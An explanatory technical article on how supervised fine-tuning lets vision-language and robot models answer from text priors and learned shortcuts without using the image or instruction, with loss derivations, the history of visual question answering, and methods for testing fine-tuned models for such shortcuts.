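# How supervised fine-tuning lets models rely on priors, and how training can correct it

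## Fine-tuning, priors and shortcuts

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the further training of an already trained model on examples that pair an input with the answer its developers want. Training adjusts the model to make that answer more probable. Developers use SFT to turn a general language model into an assistant, to make a model that handles images answer questions about them, and to teach a robot a task from recordings of a person steering it. In each case, the training signal depends only on the answer. If a model can guess the answer to a question about a photograph without using the photograph, SFT rewards the guess as much as an answer based on the image. Researchers use the term shortcut for a way of reaching the training answer that bypasses the evidence that should determine it. A shortcut may fail on inputs unlike the training data.

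### Pretraining and the supervised loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it learns to predict each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The resulting base model continues text plausibly and does little else. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", as a list of quiz questions would. SFT on instructions paired with responses, often called instruction tuning, teaches the model to answer instead.

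Both stages normally minimise the same quantity, cross-entropy. For a training set $D$ of inputs $x$, each with its demonstrated answer $y$, Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, defines the SFT loss as a sum over all the pairs:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y) \in D} -\ln p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the demonstrated answer. An answer of several tokens contributes one such term per token. Suppose the input is a photograph of a red bus and the question "What colour is the bus?", and the demonstrated answer is the single token "red". If the model gives "red" a probability of 0.9, the loss is $-\ln 0.9$, about 0.11. If the probability is only 0.1, the loss is $-\ln 0.1$, about 2.30, and training adjusts the weights much more strongly to raise it.

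The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct answer. One model may put 0.9 on "red" because the pixels of the bus are red, and another because nine in ten buses in its training set were red, and on this photograph both incur a loss of 0.11. Their losses differ only when the bus is blue. How much the blue buses raise the second model's loss over a whole dataset depends on how well the answers can be predicted from the questions alone. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that when the questions are nearly enough to determine the answers, a model that ignores the image comes close to the lowest attainable loss.

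### Models that see and models that act

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video with text and answers in text. Many VLMs contain a language model that was pretrained without images. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a design in which a pretrained vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, one for each small patch. A small network, the projector, maps each vector into the space in which the language model represents its tokens. The language model then processes the patches and the question as one sequence. LLaVA, an open model used in much of the research on shortcuts, is about the simplest case. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes it as a strong vision encoder, a conversational language model and a shallow projector between them. Some other designs first compress the image through a set of learned queries, and some let the layers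 of the language model use the visual features directly.

This construction matters for shortcuts because the language model is fully pretrained before the projector's training begins. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the text pathway therefore starts near its optimum and leaves the visual pathway with too little gradient, the signal by which training adjusts weights. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, point out that language models also learn visual facts from text, such as that the United States flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes and that chickens have two legs. A VLM built on such a language model can therefore answer many visual questions before it sees any images. Some newer VLMs train on text and images together from the start, but Vo and colleagues expect that these may also inherit biases from their text.

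Developers build a vision-language-action model (VLA) by fine-tuning a VLM on robot demonstrations. They start from a VLM because a robot policy, the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does, needs camera images and an instruction, and a VLM already takes both. They also hope, as *Physical AI* (2026) explains, that the VLA will keep knowledge the VLM learned from billions of image-text pairs. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, traces the term VLA to RT-2, which wrote robot actions as text tokens. VLAs today typically output a chunk of several future actions, and those for robot arms usually also take the robot's joint state as input.

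When a VLA outputs actions as tokens, cross-entropy applies unchanged. Most current generalist VLAs instead attach a smaller network, called an action expert, that produces continuous movements by flow matching or diffusion, methods that learn to turn random noise into a trajectory. Their loss is different, but it still compares the model's output with the demonstrated movement and doesn't measure whether the model used the instruction to produce it, so the argument about the red bus also applies here. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from the target robot remains the default way to adapt a VLA, according to Kadam and Parsa.

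### Inherited priors and newly learned regularities

Writers often use the word "prior" for two different sources of answers that can take the place of the evidence in a model's input. The pretrained prior is what the model expects from pretraining, before it uses that evidence. A learned regularity is a pattern the model picks up from the fine-tuning set.

The pretrained prior is easiest to see when a picture contradicts common knowledge. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images, one showing an ordinary subject and the other showing the same subject with an edited count, such as a rabbit with four ears. They asked 16 VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, to count the edited feature. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the edited ones, where people scored 97.5%. Of the wrong answers on edited images, 77% gave the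 usual number, whereas poor counting would have produced more varied errors. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the models apparently took the usual count from the image more than from the name. The models had also been fine-tuned, so the experiment cannot show that the expectation came from pretraining. But pretraining data repeat very often that rabbits have two ears, so a fine-tuning set is an unlikely source.

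To isolate a regularity learned in fine-tuning, one has to remove the influence of the pretrained prior. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) did roughly that in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*. They wrote multiple-choice questions about short clips of people handling objects. They then put each question to the base model (here the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B before this round of fine-tuning) three times without the video, shuffling the options, and discarded every question it got right all three times. On the remaining evaluation questions, the base model's text-only accuracy (its accuracy without the video) was 19.3%, which is below chance. After SFT it was 49.8%. The pretrained prior was little help on these questions, so most of the increase must have come from fine-tuning. Accuracy with the video also rose, from 49.1% to 89.6%, and that figure alone would have made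 the training run look successful.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, reach a similar conclusion by another measure. During the instruction tuning of LLaVA-1.5, they tracked how much more probable the demonstrated answer became than under the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage, both with and without the image. The two curves were nearly identical, which Chen and Li read as strong evidence that the text drove the improvement. They also report that the bias towards text was minimal before instruction tuning. The result is suggestive, but probably weaker evidence than they take it to be. Learning the style and length of the demonstrated answers is harmless, and it also makes those answers more probable with or without an image. The multiple-choice accuracy of Shin and colleagues is less open to this objection, because the model only has to pick an option and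 the phrasing of its answer does not affect its score.

The distinction matters in practice because a correction for one source can miss the other. Filtering the data with the base model, as Shin and colleagues did, removes questions that the pretrained prior can answer but leaves in any regularity that the model has yet to learn. For SFT, Chen and Li add a penalty that keeps the text-only probability of an answer close to the reference model's. This limits what SFT adds but leaves the inherited prior in place. Shin and colleagues propose constraining the weight update, which also leaves that prior alone by design. For preference training, a later stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, Chen and Li switch to a penalty that pushes the text-only probability below the reference model's. By that point the reference model has been through instruction tuning and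 carries the bias, so staying close to it would preserve that bias.

### Semantic and visual shortcuts

Shortcuts also differ in the information they use. A semantic shortcut relies on words or meanings. In the video questions of Shin and colleagues, the options are sentences like "moving the cup left" and "moving the cup right". If the wording of the options correlates with the correct choice anywhere in the training set, a model can use that correlation instead of the clip.

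In robots, a visual shortcut usually means that the policy relies on what it sees and ignores the instruction. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to how demonstrations are collected, with an operator repeating one task in a fixed scene. In such data, a cabinet in view almost always means "open the cabinet", and a bottle means "pick up the bottle". A policy can infer the task from the objects present and do just as well without the instruction. This stops working when the same scene allows several tasks. With a bowl, a stove and a drawer in view, the robot could put the bowl on the stove or in the drawer, and only the instruction specifies which.

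The four-eared rabbit doesn't quite fit either description. The model uses the image enough to recognise a rabbit, but then gives the number of ears rabbits normally have. So a model can depend on an image and still fail to use the part relevant to the question, and a test that only removes the image would not detect this.

### From visual question answering to shortcut learning

The problem is older than today's VLMs. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, proposed the task of visual question answering and released a dataset of about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions, but systems trained on it soon turned out to answer largely from the question. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, looked at questions that each appeared with at least 25 different images. For 56% of these questions, one model gave the same answer on at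 least half of the images. They noted that this was in some sense correct behaviour, since maximum-likelihood training is supposed to capture the statistics of the dataset. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and that always answering "yes" scored 87% on questions beginning "Do you see a". This was partly because people had written the questions while looking at the images, and asked about a clock tower, for example, only when there was one. To balance the dataset, they built VQA v2 by showing workers a question, its image and 24 similar images, and asking them to pick one of the 24 for which the answer would be different. A model could then not get both images right from the question alone. The system that had won the 2016 challenge, trained on the old data, scored 60.4%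 on the old questions and 54.2% on the balanced ones. The balance was incomplete because workers found no suitable image for 22% of questions, such as those about the colour of a banana, which is nearly always yellow.

VQA v2 weakened the regularities, but its training and test questions were still similar, so models could still score well by relying on the regularities that remained. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) therefore redivided the existing questions into VQA-CP, in which the frequent answers to each type of question differ between training and test. In one version, the most common answer to "what sport" is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The 2016 winner fell from 59.7% on VQA v2 to 36.3% on the redivided version, and another well-known system fell from 52.0% to 25.0%. The literature of the time called these regularities language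 priors, but the systems had learned them from the training set, so in present terms they are learned regularities. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) then named the general idea. It defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, and it collected examples from across the field, such as a classifier that recognised cows by the grass around them and failed on a cow at the beach. Its simplest demonstration used drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A small network learned the position and ignored the shape. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing when the positions changed. Rules based on shape, position or the number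 of white pixels all fit the training images, so testing on images from the same distribution cannot show which rule the network learned.

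## Why the training loss permits shortcuts

Ahmed and colleagues prove that cross-entropy penalises a model for ignoring the image by exactly as much as the image would have improved its predictions. When the question nearly determines the answer, this penalty is tiny, and the model's starting point can matter more.

### The cost of ignoring the image

Let $Q$ be a question, $V$ its image and $A$ the demonstrated answer, all drawn from the distribution behind the training set. The expected loss is the average of $-\ln p_\theta(A \mid Q, V)$ over that distribution. The proof assumes a model flexible enough to represent any distribution of answers given its inputs, and compares the lowest expected loss it can reach with the lowest it can reach if its answers can't depend on $V$.

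Start with a single situation $c$, which stands for everything the model uses. In that situation answers occur with probabilities $p(a \mid c)$, and the model predicts them with probabilities $r(a)$. Its expected loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_a p(a \mid c)\,\ln r(a) \;=\; H\big(p(\cdot \mid c)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,r\big)$$

The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain the answer remains once $c$ is known, and no model can reduce it. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities $r(a)$ are from the true probabilities $p(a \mid c)$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal for every answer. So the loss is lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities, and the loss that remains is the entropy.

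For a model that uses both inputs, $c$ is the question together with the image. Its best prediction is $p(a \mid q, v)$, and its average loss is then $H(A \mid Q, V)$. A model that ignores the image has to make the same prediction for every image that comes with a question, so $c$ is the question alone. The best it can do is $p(a \mid q)$, with an average loss of $H(A \mid Q)$. Subtracting one from the other gives the result, which is Proposition 1 of Ahmed and colleagues:

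$$L_{\text{text}} - L_{\text{best}} \;=\; H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) \;=\; I(A; V \mid Q)$$

The last term is the conditional mutual information, which is how much the image tells about the answer once the question is known.

Take the question "What colour is the banana?" and suppose that 95% of the bananas in the training images are yellow, the rest are green, and the image always settles which. A model that uses the image can reach a loss of zero. The best model that ignores it gives "yellow" a probability of 0.95 every time, and its average loss is

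$$-0.95 \ln 0.95 - 0.05 \ln 0.05 \approx 0.199$$

The loss is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. It is only 0.05 nats on each yellow banana and 3.00 on each green one, but green bananas are rare, so the average stays low. If 99% of the bananas were yellow, the average would fall to 0.056 nats, although a model that picks the more likely answer would still get every green banana wrong.

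The increase in loss looks even smaller in a training log. Suppose the demonstrated answer is a sentence of 40 tokens and the image matters only for the colour word. Ignoring the image then raises the average loss per token by about 0.005 nats, which is easy to miss among the ordinary fluctuations of a training run. If every banana in the training set is yellow, ignoring the image does not raise the loss at all.

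Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the training loss "cannot identify grounding", and that neither longer training nor more data from the same distribution would separate the two models. This is strictly true only if I(A;V|Q), the gap between the lowest loss achievable without the image and with it, is zero. As long as some bananas are green, a model that uses the image has the lowest loss, and enough data and optimisation would in principle find it. But real training stops above the minimum, and if the gap is smaller than the distance that remains, a model that ignores the image can do as well as one that uses it. If the gap is zero, the image doesn't help predict the answer. In that case, even the contrast between right and wrong images that Ahmed and colleagues add to the loss makes no difference, and the training data have to change.

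In the derivation, $V$ can be any part of the input, as long as the rest is treated as information the model already uses. For the four-eared rabbit, $V$ is the number of ears, and the rest of the picture counts as known. In ordinary photographs, the number of ears adds almost no information once the animal is recognisable as a rabbit, so a model can skip the counting with almost no increase in training loss. A robot policy may ignore the instruction in the same way, and a matching bound holds for that case.

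The size of the gap in real datasets is hard to determine because nobody knows the true probabilities. Ahmed and colleagues provide a rough guide. They gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4,751 questions from ten datasets, with and without the images. The image raised average accuracy from 12% to 89% on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, but only from 41% to 43% on the medical examination questions of MedXpertQA. The small gain on MedXpertQA could mean that the wording of the questions nearly determines the answers, or that the models cannot interpret the images. The conditional mutual information would be small only in the first case, and Ahmed and colleagues say that these accuracies do not estimate it.

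They also report that for 46% of the questions, at least one of the five models answered correctly without the image. Much of this is probably luck, so it isn't strong evidence that text suffices. On multiple-choice questions the figure was 61%, while five models guessing at random would have reached 70%.

### Why optimisation may favour the shortcut

A low loss makes the shortcut possible, but Ahmed and colleagues note that their proof does not show that the optimiser selects it. Whether it does depends on how the loss changes the weights during training.

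For each example, cross-entropy pushes up the model's score for the demonstrated answer with a strength of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that answer. Consider a weight that connects the colour of the pixels to the answer, with yellow coded as +1 and green as −1. If the model starts with no preference between the two colours, every banana pushes this weight in the right direction with a strength of 0.5. Suppose instead that the model has learned from the question alone to give "yellow" a probability of 0.95. A yellow banana then pushes with a strength of 0.05 and a green one with 0.95, but only one banana in twenty is green, so the average push is 0.095, less than a fifth of the original 0.5. If all bananas are yellow, the push shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more confident.

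A VLM built on a pretrained language model begins fine-tuning near this second state. It has already learned from text that bananas are yellow, so it can predict most of the answers from the text alone, and little of the loss remains to train the connection to the image.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. The paper analyzes a class of examples with two features, each sufficient to identify the class. One feature is present in every example and the other in only some. The network learns the frequent feature first, and this slows its learning of the rarer one, because the examples that contain the rarer feature are by then mostly classified correctly.

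*Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the idea from how fast a network learns to what it ends up learning. In the paper's simplest demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units has to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line can separate the classes, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the points are shifted slightly, opening a gap just wide enough for a straight line, the network uses only the horizontal coordinate, even though the resulting boundary passes very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

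The formal definition uses the strength $s_i$ of a feature $i$ in the training data and the response $z_j^*$ of the fully trained network to another feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d (s_i^2)} < 0$$

The paper proves that when two features of unequal strength overlap in the same examples, making the stronger one even stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to the weaker one. The proof covers two-class problems and networks so wide that their output is approximately linear in their weights. It also includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

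A VLM is far from meeting those assumptions, since its language model starts with features learned from other data, so Ahmed and colleagues are applying the result by analogy. The analogy seems reasonable, because the gradient weakens as a result of cross-entropy itself, however the model became confident. But in the two-dimensional example, the network neglected the second coordinate only when the first could explain every point. In the banana data, the question doesn't explain 5% of the answers, and those examples continue to produce large gradients. Starvation would therefore probably delay the use of the image, and prevent it only if there were no exceptions or training ended early. *Gradient Starvation* also notes that neglecting the weaker features may prevent overfitting if the dominant feature is equally reliable in testing.

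In *Let ViT Speak*, Fang, Lan and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on the role of the language model. They trained vision encoders by having a single network take in image patches and predict the caption. In one comparison, they trained two versions of a network with the architecture of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on a billion image-caption samples. One started from the language model's pretrained weights and the other from random weights. They then froze each encoder, attached it to a larger language model, fine-tuned that model and tested the result on 14 benchmarks. The version that started from random weights scored higher on average, at 56.0 against 54.8.

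The average difference is small, and about three quarters of it comes from three benchmarks that require reading charts, documents and other text in images. On one of them, OCRBench, the version trained from scratch scored 36.0 and the other scored 29.5. The two were about equal on general questions about photographs. This is roughly what one would expect if the pretrained model had relied on language to predict captions, because knowing a language helps little in predicting the particular words and numbers printed in an image.

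The attention patterns fit this explanation. When generating a caption, the version with pretrained weights directed much of its attention to the words of the prompt, especially the first two tokens, and little to the image. The version trained from scratch attended much more to the image. Fang and colleagues suggest that a pretrained language model can lower the captioning loss partly by adapting its existing language ability, which reduces the pressure to learn from the image.

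The experiment is only indirect evidence about SFT, because it pretrains a vision encoder and measures how useful the resulting visual features are, not whether the model takes shortcuts. Attention is also an imperfect guide to what determines an answer. And developers of assistants can't apply the result by discarding the language model, because they need its other abilities.

### Inputs that the loss never covers

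Training sets for VLMs normally pair each question with the image it is about. The loss is an average over those pairs, so it doesn't measure how the model answers when the image is blank or wrong. Two models can agree on every training pair, and so have the same loss, but behave differently when the image is missing. This is the part of Proposition 2 that Ahmed and colleagues prove. For example, when asked what color the banana is, one model may reply that it sees no banana, while the other may answer "yellow". Ahmed and colleagues use the term "mirage" for responses like the second, in which the model answers as if it had received the evidence.

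The rest of the proposition is a hypothesis about what the model does instead. Suppose it fills in the missing image by averaging over the images it expects to accompany such a question:

$$p_\theta(a \mid q, \text{no image}) = \sum_v w_q(v)\; p_\theta(a \mid q, v)$$

The weight $w_q(v)$ is the model's probability that question $q$ comes with image $v$. If one kind of image has most of the weight, the model answers as though it had seen that kind. Ahmed and colleagues add that people tend to ask about an image because something in it is noteworthy, so the imagined image should tend to be noteworthy too. They connect this with a skew towards alarming findings that Asadi and colleagues observed in mirages.

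Suppose a model answers perfectly whenever it has an image, and the probabilities it assigns to possible images match the training distribution. The weighted average in the formula then equals $p(a \mid q)$, which is also what the best model that ignores images predicts. Without an image, both models give "yellow" a probability of 0.95. When shown a green banana, the first model answers "green", while the second still favours "yellow". So we can't conclude from a model's confident answers without an image that it ignores images when it has them.

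For example, Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ordinary pairs of questions and valid images. This raised its accuracy on valid images from 49.0% to 56.2%, but it also raised the rate of mirage responses from 44.7% to 96.4% on 1,500 inputs in which the image was blank or belonged to another question.

Most of the increase from fine-tuning could come from the model learning to give a bare answer to every question, rather than from neglect of the image. The demonstrated answers were typically only three tokens long. The judge that scored the responses accepted one only if it acknowledged the problem or described what the unrelated image really showed, which is hard to do in three tokens. In a separate test, Ahmed and colleagues instructed the original model, with no further training, to answer directly without explanation. Its mirage rate rose from 44.7% to 89.9%.

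This still supports the general point that a model trained on valid pairs has to extrapolate on other inputs. Before fine-tuning, the model avoided a mirage on more than half of the invalid inputs, so extrapolation need not go badly. As a remedy, Ahmed and colleagues add invalid inputs to the training data, with a refusal as the demonstrated answer.

### Likelihood gains with and without the image

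The two curves that Chen and Li tracked while tuning LLaVA-1.5 were an attempt to observe the neglect of the image as it developed. The curves plot these quantities:

$$R = \ln \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x, v)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, v)}, \qquad B = \ln \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $v$ the image, $y$ the demonstrated answer and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. $R$ is the gain in log-probability with the image and $B$ the gain without it. Chen and Li define $B$ as the model's language bias. Because $B$ closely followed $R$, they argue that the text drove the improvement.

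Rearranging the definitions makes it clearer what the curves can establish:

$$R - B = \ln \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x, v)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} - \ln \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, v)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Each term on the right measures how much the image helps a model predict the answer, one for the model in training and one for the reference model. If $R$ and $B$ are equal, the image helps as much as it did before instruction tuning, which could already have been a lot. LLaVA had already been trained on image-text pairs by then, so the reference model could presumably use images to some extent.

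Gains from learning format and style could hide even a real increase in the use of the image. In the banana example with the 40-token answer, suppose the reference model gives each of the 39 tokens other than the colour word a probability of 0.3, and that tuning raises this to 0.8 with or without the image. This adds 38.3 nats to both curves. Suppose also that the reference model gives each colour a probability of 0.5, and that tuning teaches the model to read the colour perfectly from the image and to give "yellow" a probability of 0.95 when the image is absent. On average, $R$ then ends at 38.9 and $B$ at 38.7. The two curves would look nearly identical on a plot, even though the model makes perfect use of the image.

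The numbers are invented, but there is reason to think format mattered a great deal in the real experiment. Chen and Li report that before instruction tuning the model could produce only series of short descriptive phrases. The tuning data contained conversations, questions about text in images and several other kinds of task, so the model had many new forms of answer to learn. The definition of language bias also includes things a good model should learn. For example, learning that most bananas are yellow raises a model's $B$, whether or not the model also uses the image.

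Chen and Li ran two further checks, but neither removes the difficulty. First, they froze the vision encoder while training a related model, LLaVA-NeXT, and found that this hardly changed how language bias developed. They infer that the bias comes mainly from the training objective. But $B$ is computed without an image, so freezing the vision encoder should have little effect on it anyway. Second, they added 160,000 human-written captions to the tuning data and found that their penalty on language bias still improved the results. They take this as evidence that the bias is not an artefact of one dataset. It is evidence that the penalty is useful on more than one data mixture, but it doesn't show how much of the rise in $B$ came from shortcuts. Proposition 1 also makes it doubtful that the objective can be separated from the data in this way, because cross-entropy permits a model to ignore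 the image, but the data determine how much doing so increases the loss.

Their analysis of preference training gives somewhat stronger evidence. They continued with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer against a rejected one, relative to the reference model. For the preferred answers, $B$ rose faster than $R$, so by the identity above, the advantage from having the image shrank. A general improvement in style that helped equally with and without the image could not have caused this, but a ceiling effect might have. If the model already gives a word a probability of 0.9 with the image, it can gain at most 0.11 nats on that word, whereas without the image it may start at 0.3 and gain up to 1.20 nats.

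With a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the gain with the image stayed more clearly above the gain without it. Chen and Li think the model's more powerful vision encoder is the likely reason. They could not repeat the instruction-tuning analysis on it, because the data and checkpoints from that stage are not public.

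## Testing a fine-tuned model for shortcuts

Neither a low training loss nor a high accuracy shows whether a model uses its image, so a test for shortcuts has to change the input and see what happens to the answers. The base model needs the same tests as the fine-tuned one. Otherwise an inherited habit can look like an effect of fine-tuning. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Score both models with the full input.
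2. Score both with the evidence withheld and everything else unchanged.
3. Repeat these measurements on data from another distribution.
4. Swap or edit the evidence and check whether the answer follows.
5. Compare each model's uncertainty with and without the evidence.

Shin and colleagues carried out every step except the fourth with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their training clips came from Something-Something v2, a dataset that labels each clip with a template such as "moving [something] up". They chose 47 templates and grouped them into 16 families whose members differ only in what happens over time. The wrong options for a question came mostly from the same family as the right one, so recognising a hand and a cup should not be enough to answer it. They fine-tuned on about 57,000 questions. To test under distribution shift, where the test data differ from the training data, they used Perception Test,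 which has different videos and freely written questions and options.

| | Something-Something v2, base | Something-Something v2, after SFT | Perception Test, base | Perception Test, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with video | 49.1% | 89.6% | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| Accuracy without video | 19.3% | 49.8% | 21.3% | 38.3% |
| Accuracy of random guessing | 25.7% | 25.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Entropy with video (nats) | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
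| Entropy without video (nats) | 1.04 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

### Accuracy with and without the evidence

The rise in accuracy with the video shows that the model learned the training distribution, but it could have done so by learning to follow the motion in the clips or by learning to recognise the wording of correct options. Text-only accuracy partly separates these possibilities. It rose by 30.5 points, while the gap between accuracy with and without the video grew from 29.8 to 39.8 points, so the model apparently learned a shortcut and also learned to use the video better.

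The size of the text-only increase depends on the blind filter, in which Shin and colleagues discarded every question that the base model answered correctly in all three attempts without the video. The filter removed about 11% of the evaluation questions.

A filter like this selects for the base model's mistakes, which is why the base model scores below chance. Its text-only accuracy is about 28% if the discarded questions are put back and counted as correct. A fine-tuned model that had learned no shortcut, but no longer made the same guesses as the base model, would score at chance on the filtered questions, about 25.7%. This would look like a gain of six points, so the fine-tuned model is worth comparing with chance as well as with the base model. On Something-Something v2 the conclusion still holds, because 49.8% is 24 points above chance.

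Shin and colleagues then checked whether the shortcut depended on the details of training. Text-only accuracy was far above chance after the first epoch (one pass through the data) and stayed there, so stopping early would not have avoided the shortcut. Accuracy was far above chance even with only 1,000 training questions, and rose as they added more. They repeated the experiment on seven VLMs built on five families of language model, with up to 32 billion parameters, and each gained at least 20 points in text-only accuracy. Reshuffling the options in every epoch left text-only accuracy at 49.4%, which rules out a preference for a certain letter as the explanation. They did not identify the regularity that the models relied on.

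All of these runs used the same dataset, so they show that the shortcut persists across training recipes, but not that every dataset contains one as strong. When Shin and colleagues fine-tuned on two other video datasets, NExT-QA and STAR, text-only accuracy rose by 8.1 and 11.6 points, while accuracy with the video rose by only 0.8 and 2.6 points. The filter may again account for part of the text-only gain.

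Withholding the video might make the model behave oddly, because it was never trained on such inputs. Shin and colleagues addressed this by leaving the video in the input and blocking attention from the text tokens to the video tokens. The fine-tuned model then scored 49.5%, almost the same as with no video. Blocked attention is also unusual for the model, but getting similar results from two different interventions makes it less likely that either is misleading.

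Neither intervention shows what the model does when it can use the video. With the attention blocked, the fine-tuned model still correctly answered about half of the questions it got right with the video. When it could use the video, it may have relied on the text, the video or both for those questions.

### How much the text gives away

A VLM may get a low text-only score just because it hasn't learned the relevant pattern. Training a model without images is a more direct test of how well the questions can be answered from their text alone. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) did this with ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 four-option questions about chest X-rays. It fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with no vision encoder on 100,000 of the training questions, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, the model scored higher than all the frontier multimodal models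 in the comparison, and more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. Qwen2.5 was released about nine months before the benchmark, so its pretraining data is unlikely to have included the questions.

This is strong evidence about the dataset. A VLM fine-tuned on ReXVQA could reach the top score without using any X-rays, although the experiment doesn't show that any VLM does so. The result is only weak evidence about the skill of radiologists, who had presumably not practised on 100,000 questions written in the same way as the test.

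A text-only model can also put a limit on the conditional mutual information. Let $L_{\text{blind}}$ be its average loss on new questions from the same distribution. In expectation this cannot fall below $H(A \mid Q)$, the lowest loss possible without the image, and the image cannot remove more uncertainty than there is. So

$$I(A; V \mid Q) \;\le\; H(A \mid Q) \;\le\; L_{\text{blind}}$$

If the text-only model reaches a loss of 0.1 nats, a VLM can ignore the image on this data and still come within 0.1 nats of the lowest possible loss. A high loss doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a stronger text-only model might do better. Still, the check is worth running before fine-tuning because it takes little compute.

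Asadi and colleagues also tested four frontier models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six existing benchmarks. Without the images or video, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This ratio exaggerates the role of the text because it includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes/no questions, which random guessing gets right half the time. A model that scores 70% with the images could therefore keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing.

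Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the models being compared answers correctly without the image. When they did this with three models on three benchmarks, only about a quarter of the questions remained. Their rule is much stricter than the one Shin and colleagues used. It would delete 58% of four-option questions if three models guessed at random, whereas the rule of Shin and colleagues would delete 1.6% if a single model guessed at random three times. The stricter rule gives a cleaner comparison between models but discards many sound questions. On the remaining questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, compared with 61.5% on the full set. Random guessing among five options would score 20%, so the model probably often repeated the wrong answer it had given without the image.

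### Removing the image silently or telling the model to guess

To find questions that don't need an image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with silent removal, which removes the image without changing the prompt. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when they told it the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, accuracy was higher with silent removal in 23 subjects and lower in five.

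Asadi and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the model cautious, so it reasons only from what the question openly states. When the image is removed silently, the model carries on as though it had one and can draw on patterns it wouldn't offer as reasons for a guess. They describe this explanation as an inference, and they didn't test it inside the model.

For a fine-tuned model, SFT offers a simpler explanation for part of the difference between silently removing the image and telling the model to guess without it. SFT raises the probability of an answer after a particular kind of prompt. Silent removal leaves the prompt's wording unchanged, so anything the model has learned to associate with that wording still applies. Adding a sentence about a missing image makes the prompt unlike those in the training set, and in this experiment the addition also asked the model to give a reason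 for its choice. Silent removal is therefore the better test for a shortcut learned in SFT, and a test that tells the model to guess is likely to underestimate the shortcut's effect.

Even a test that silently removes the image may mix two kinds of behaviour. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that a model sometimes answers directly from patterns in the text and sometimes from an imagined image in its internal activations. If so, cleaning up the text would help only with the first. They paired responses to two wordings of the same question about the same image. For one wording, the model had given nearly the same answer with and without the image, and for the other, it had declined to answer without the image. A simple classifier that compared the model's activations during the two with-image responses could tell which was which in 71% to 97% of pairs,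 depending on the model and benchmark. It did best on VQA-RAD, where the text offers few clues, which the researchers take as a sign of imagined images. However, matching answers are only a proxy for ignoring the image, since a model that reads the image correctly may happen to give the same answer it would have guessed without it.

### Data from another distribution

On Perception Test, fine-tuning left accuracy with the video at 61.1% but raised text-only accuracy from 21.3% to 38.3%, so the gap between the two shrank from 39.8 to 22.8 points. Shin and colleagues conclude from the smaller gap that the shortcut replaced part of what the model had drawn from the video.

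The blind filter makes this look stronger than it is. The questions have three options, so random guessing scores 33.3%, and the filter had pushed the base model 12 points below that. A fine-tuned model that guessed at random would therefore have gained 12 points, so only about five points of the 17-point increase are above chance. Shin and colleagues provide better evidence of a loss with a second model, which they trained on the same data with their own correction, a constraint on the weight update. It scored 64.3% with the video, so the training data contained something useful that the model did not learn through ordinary SFT.

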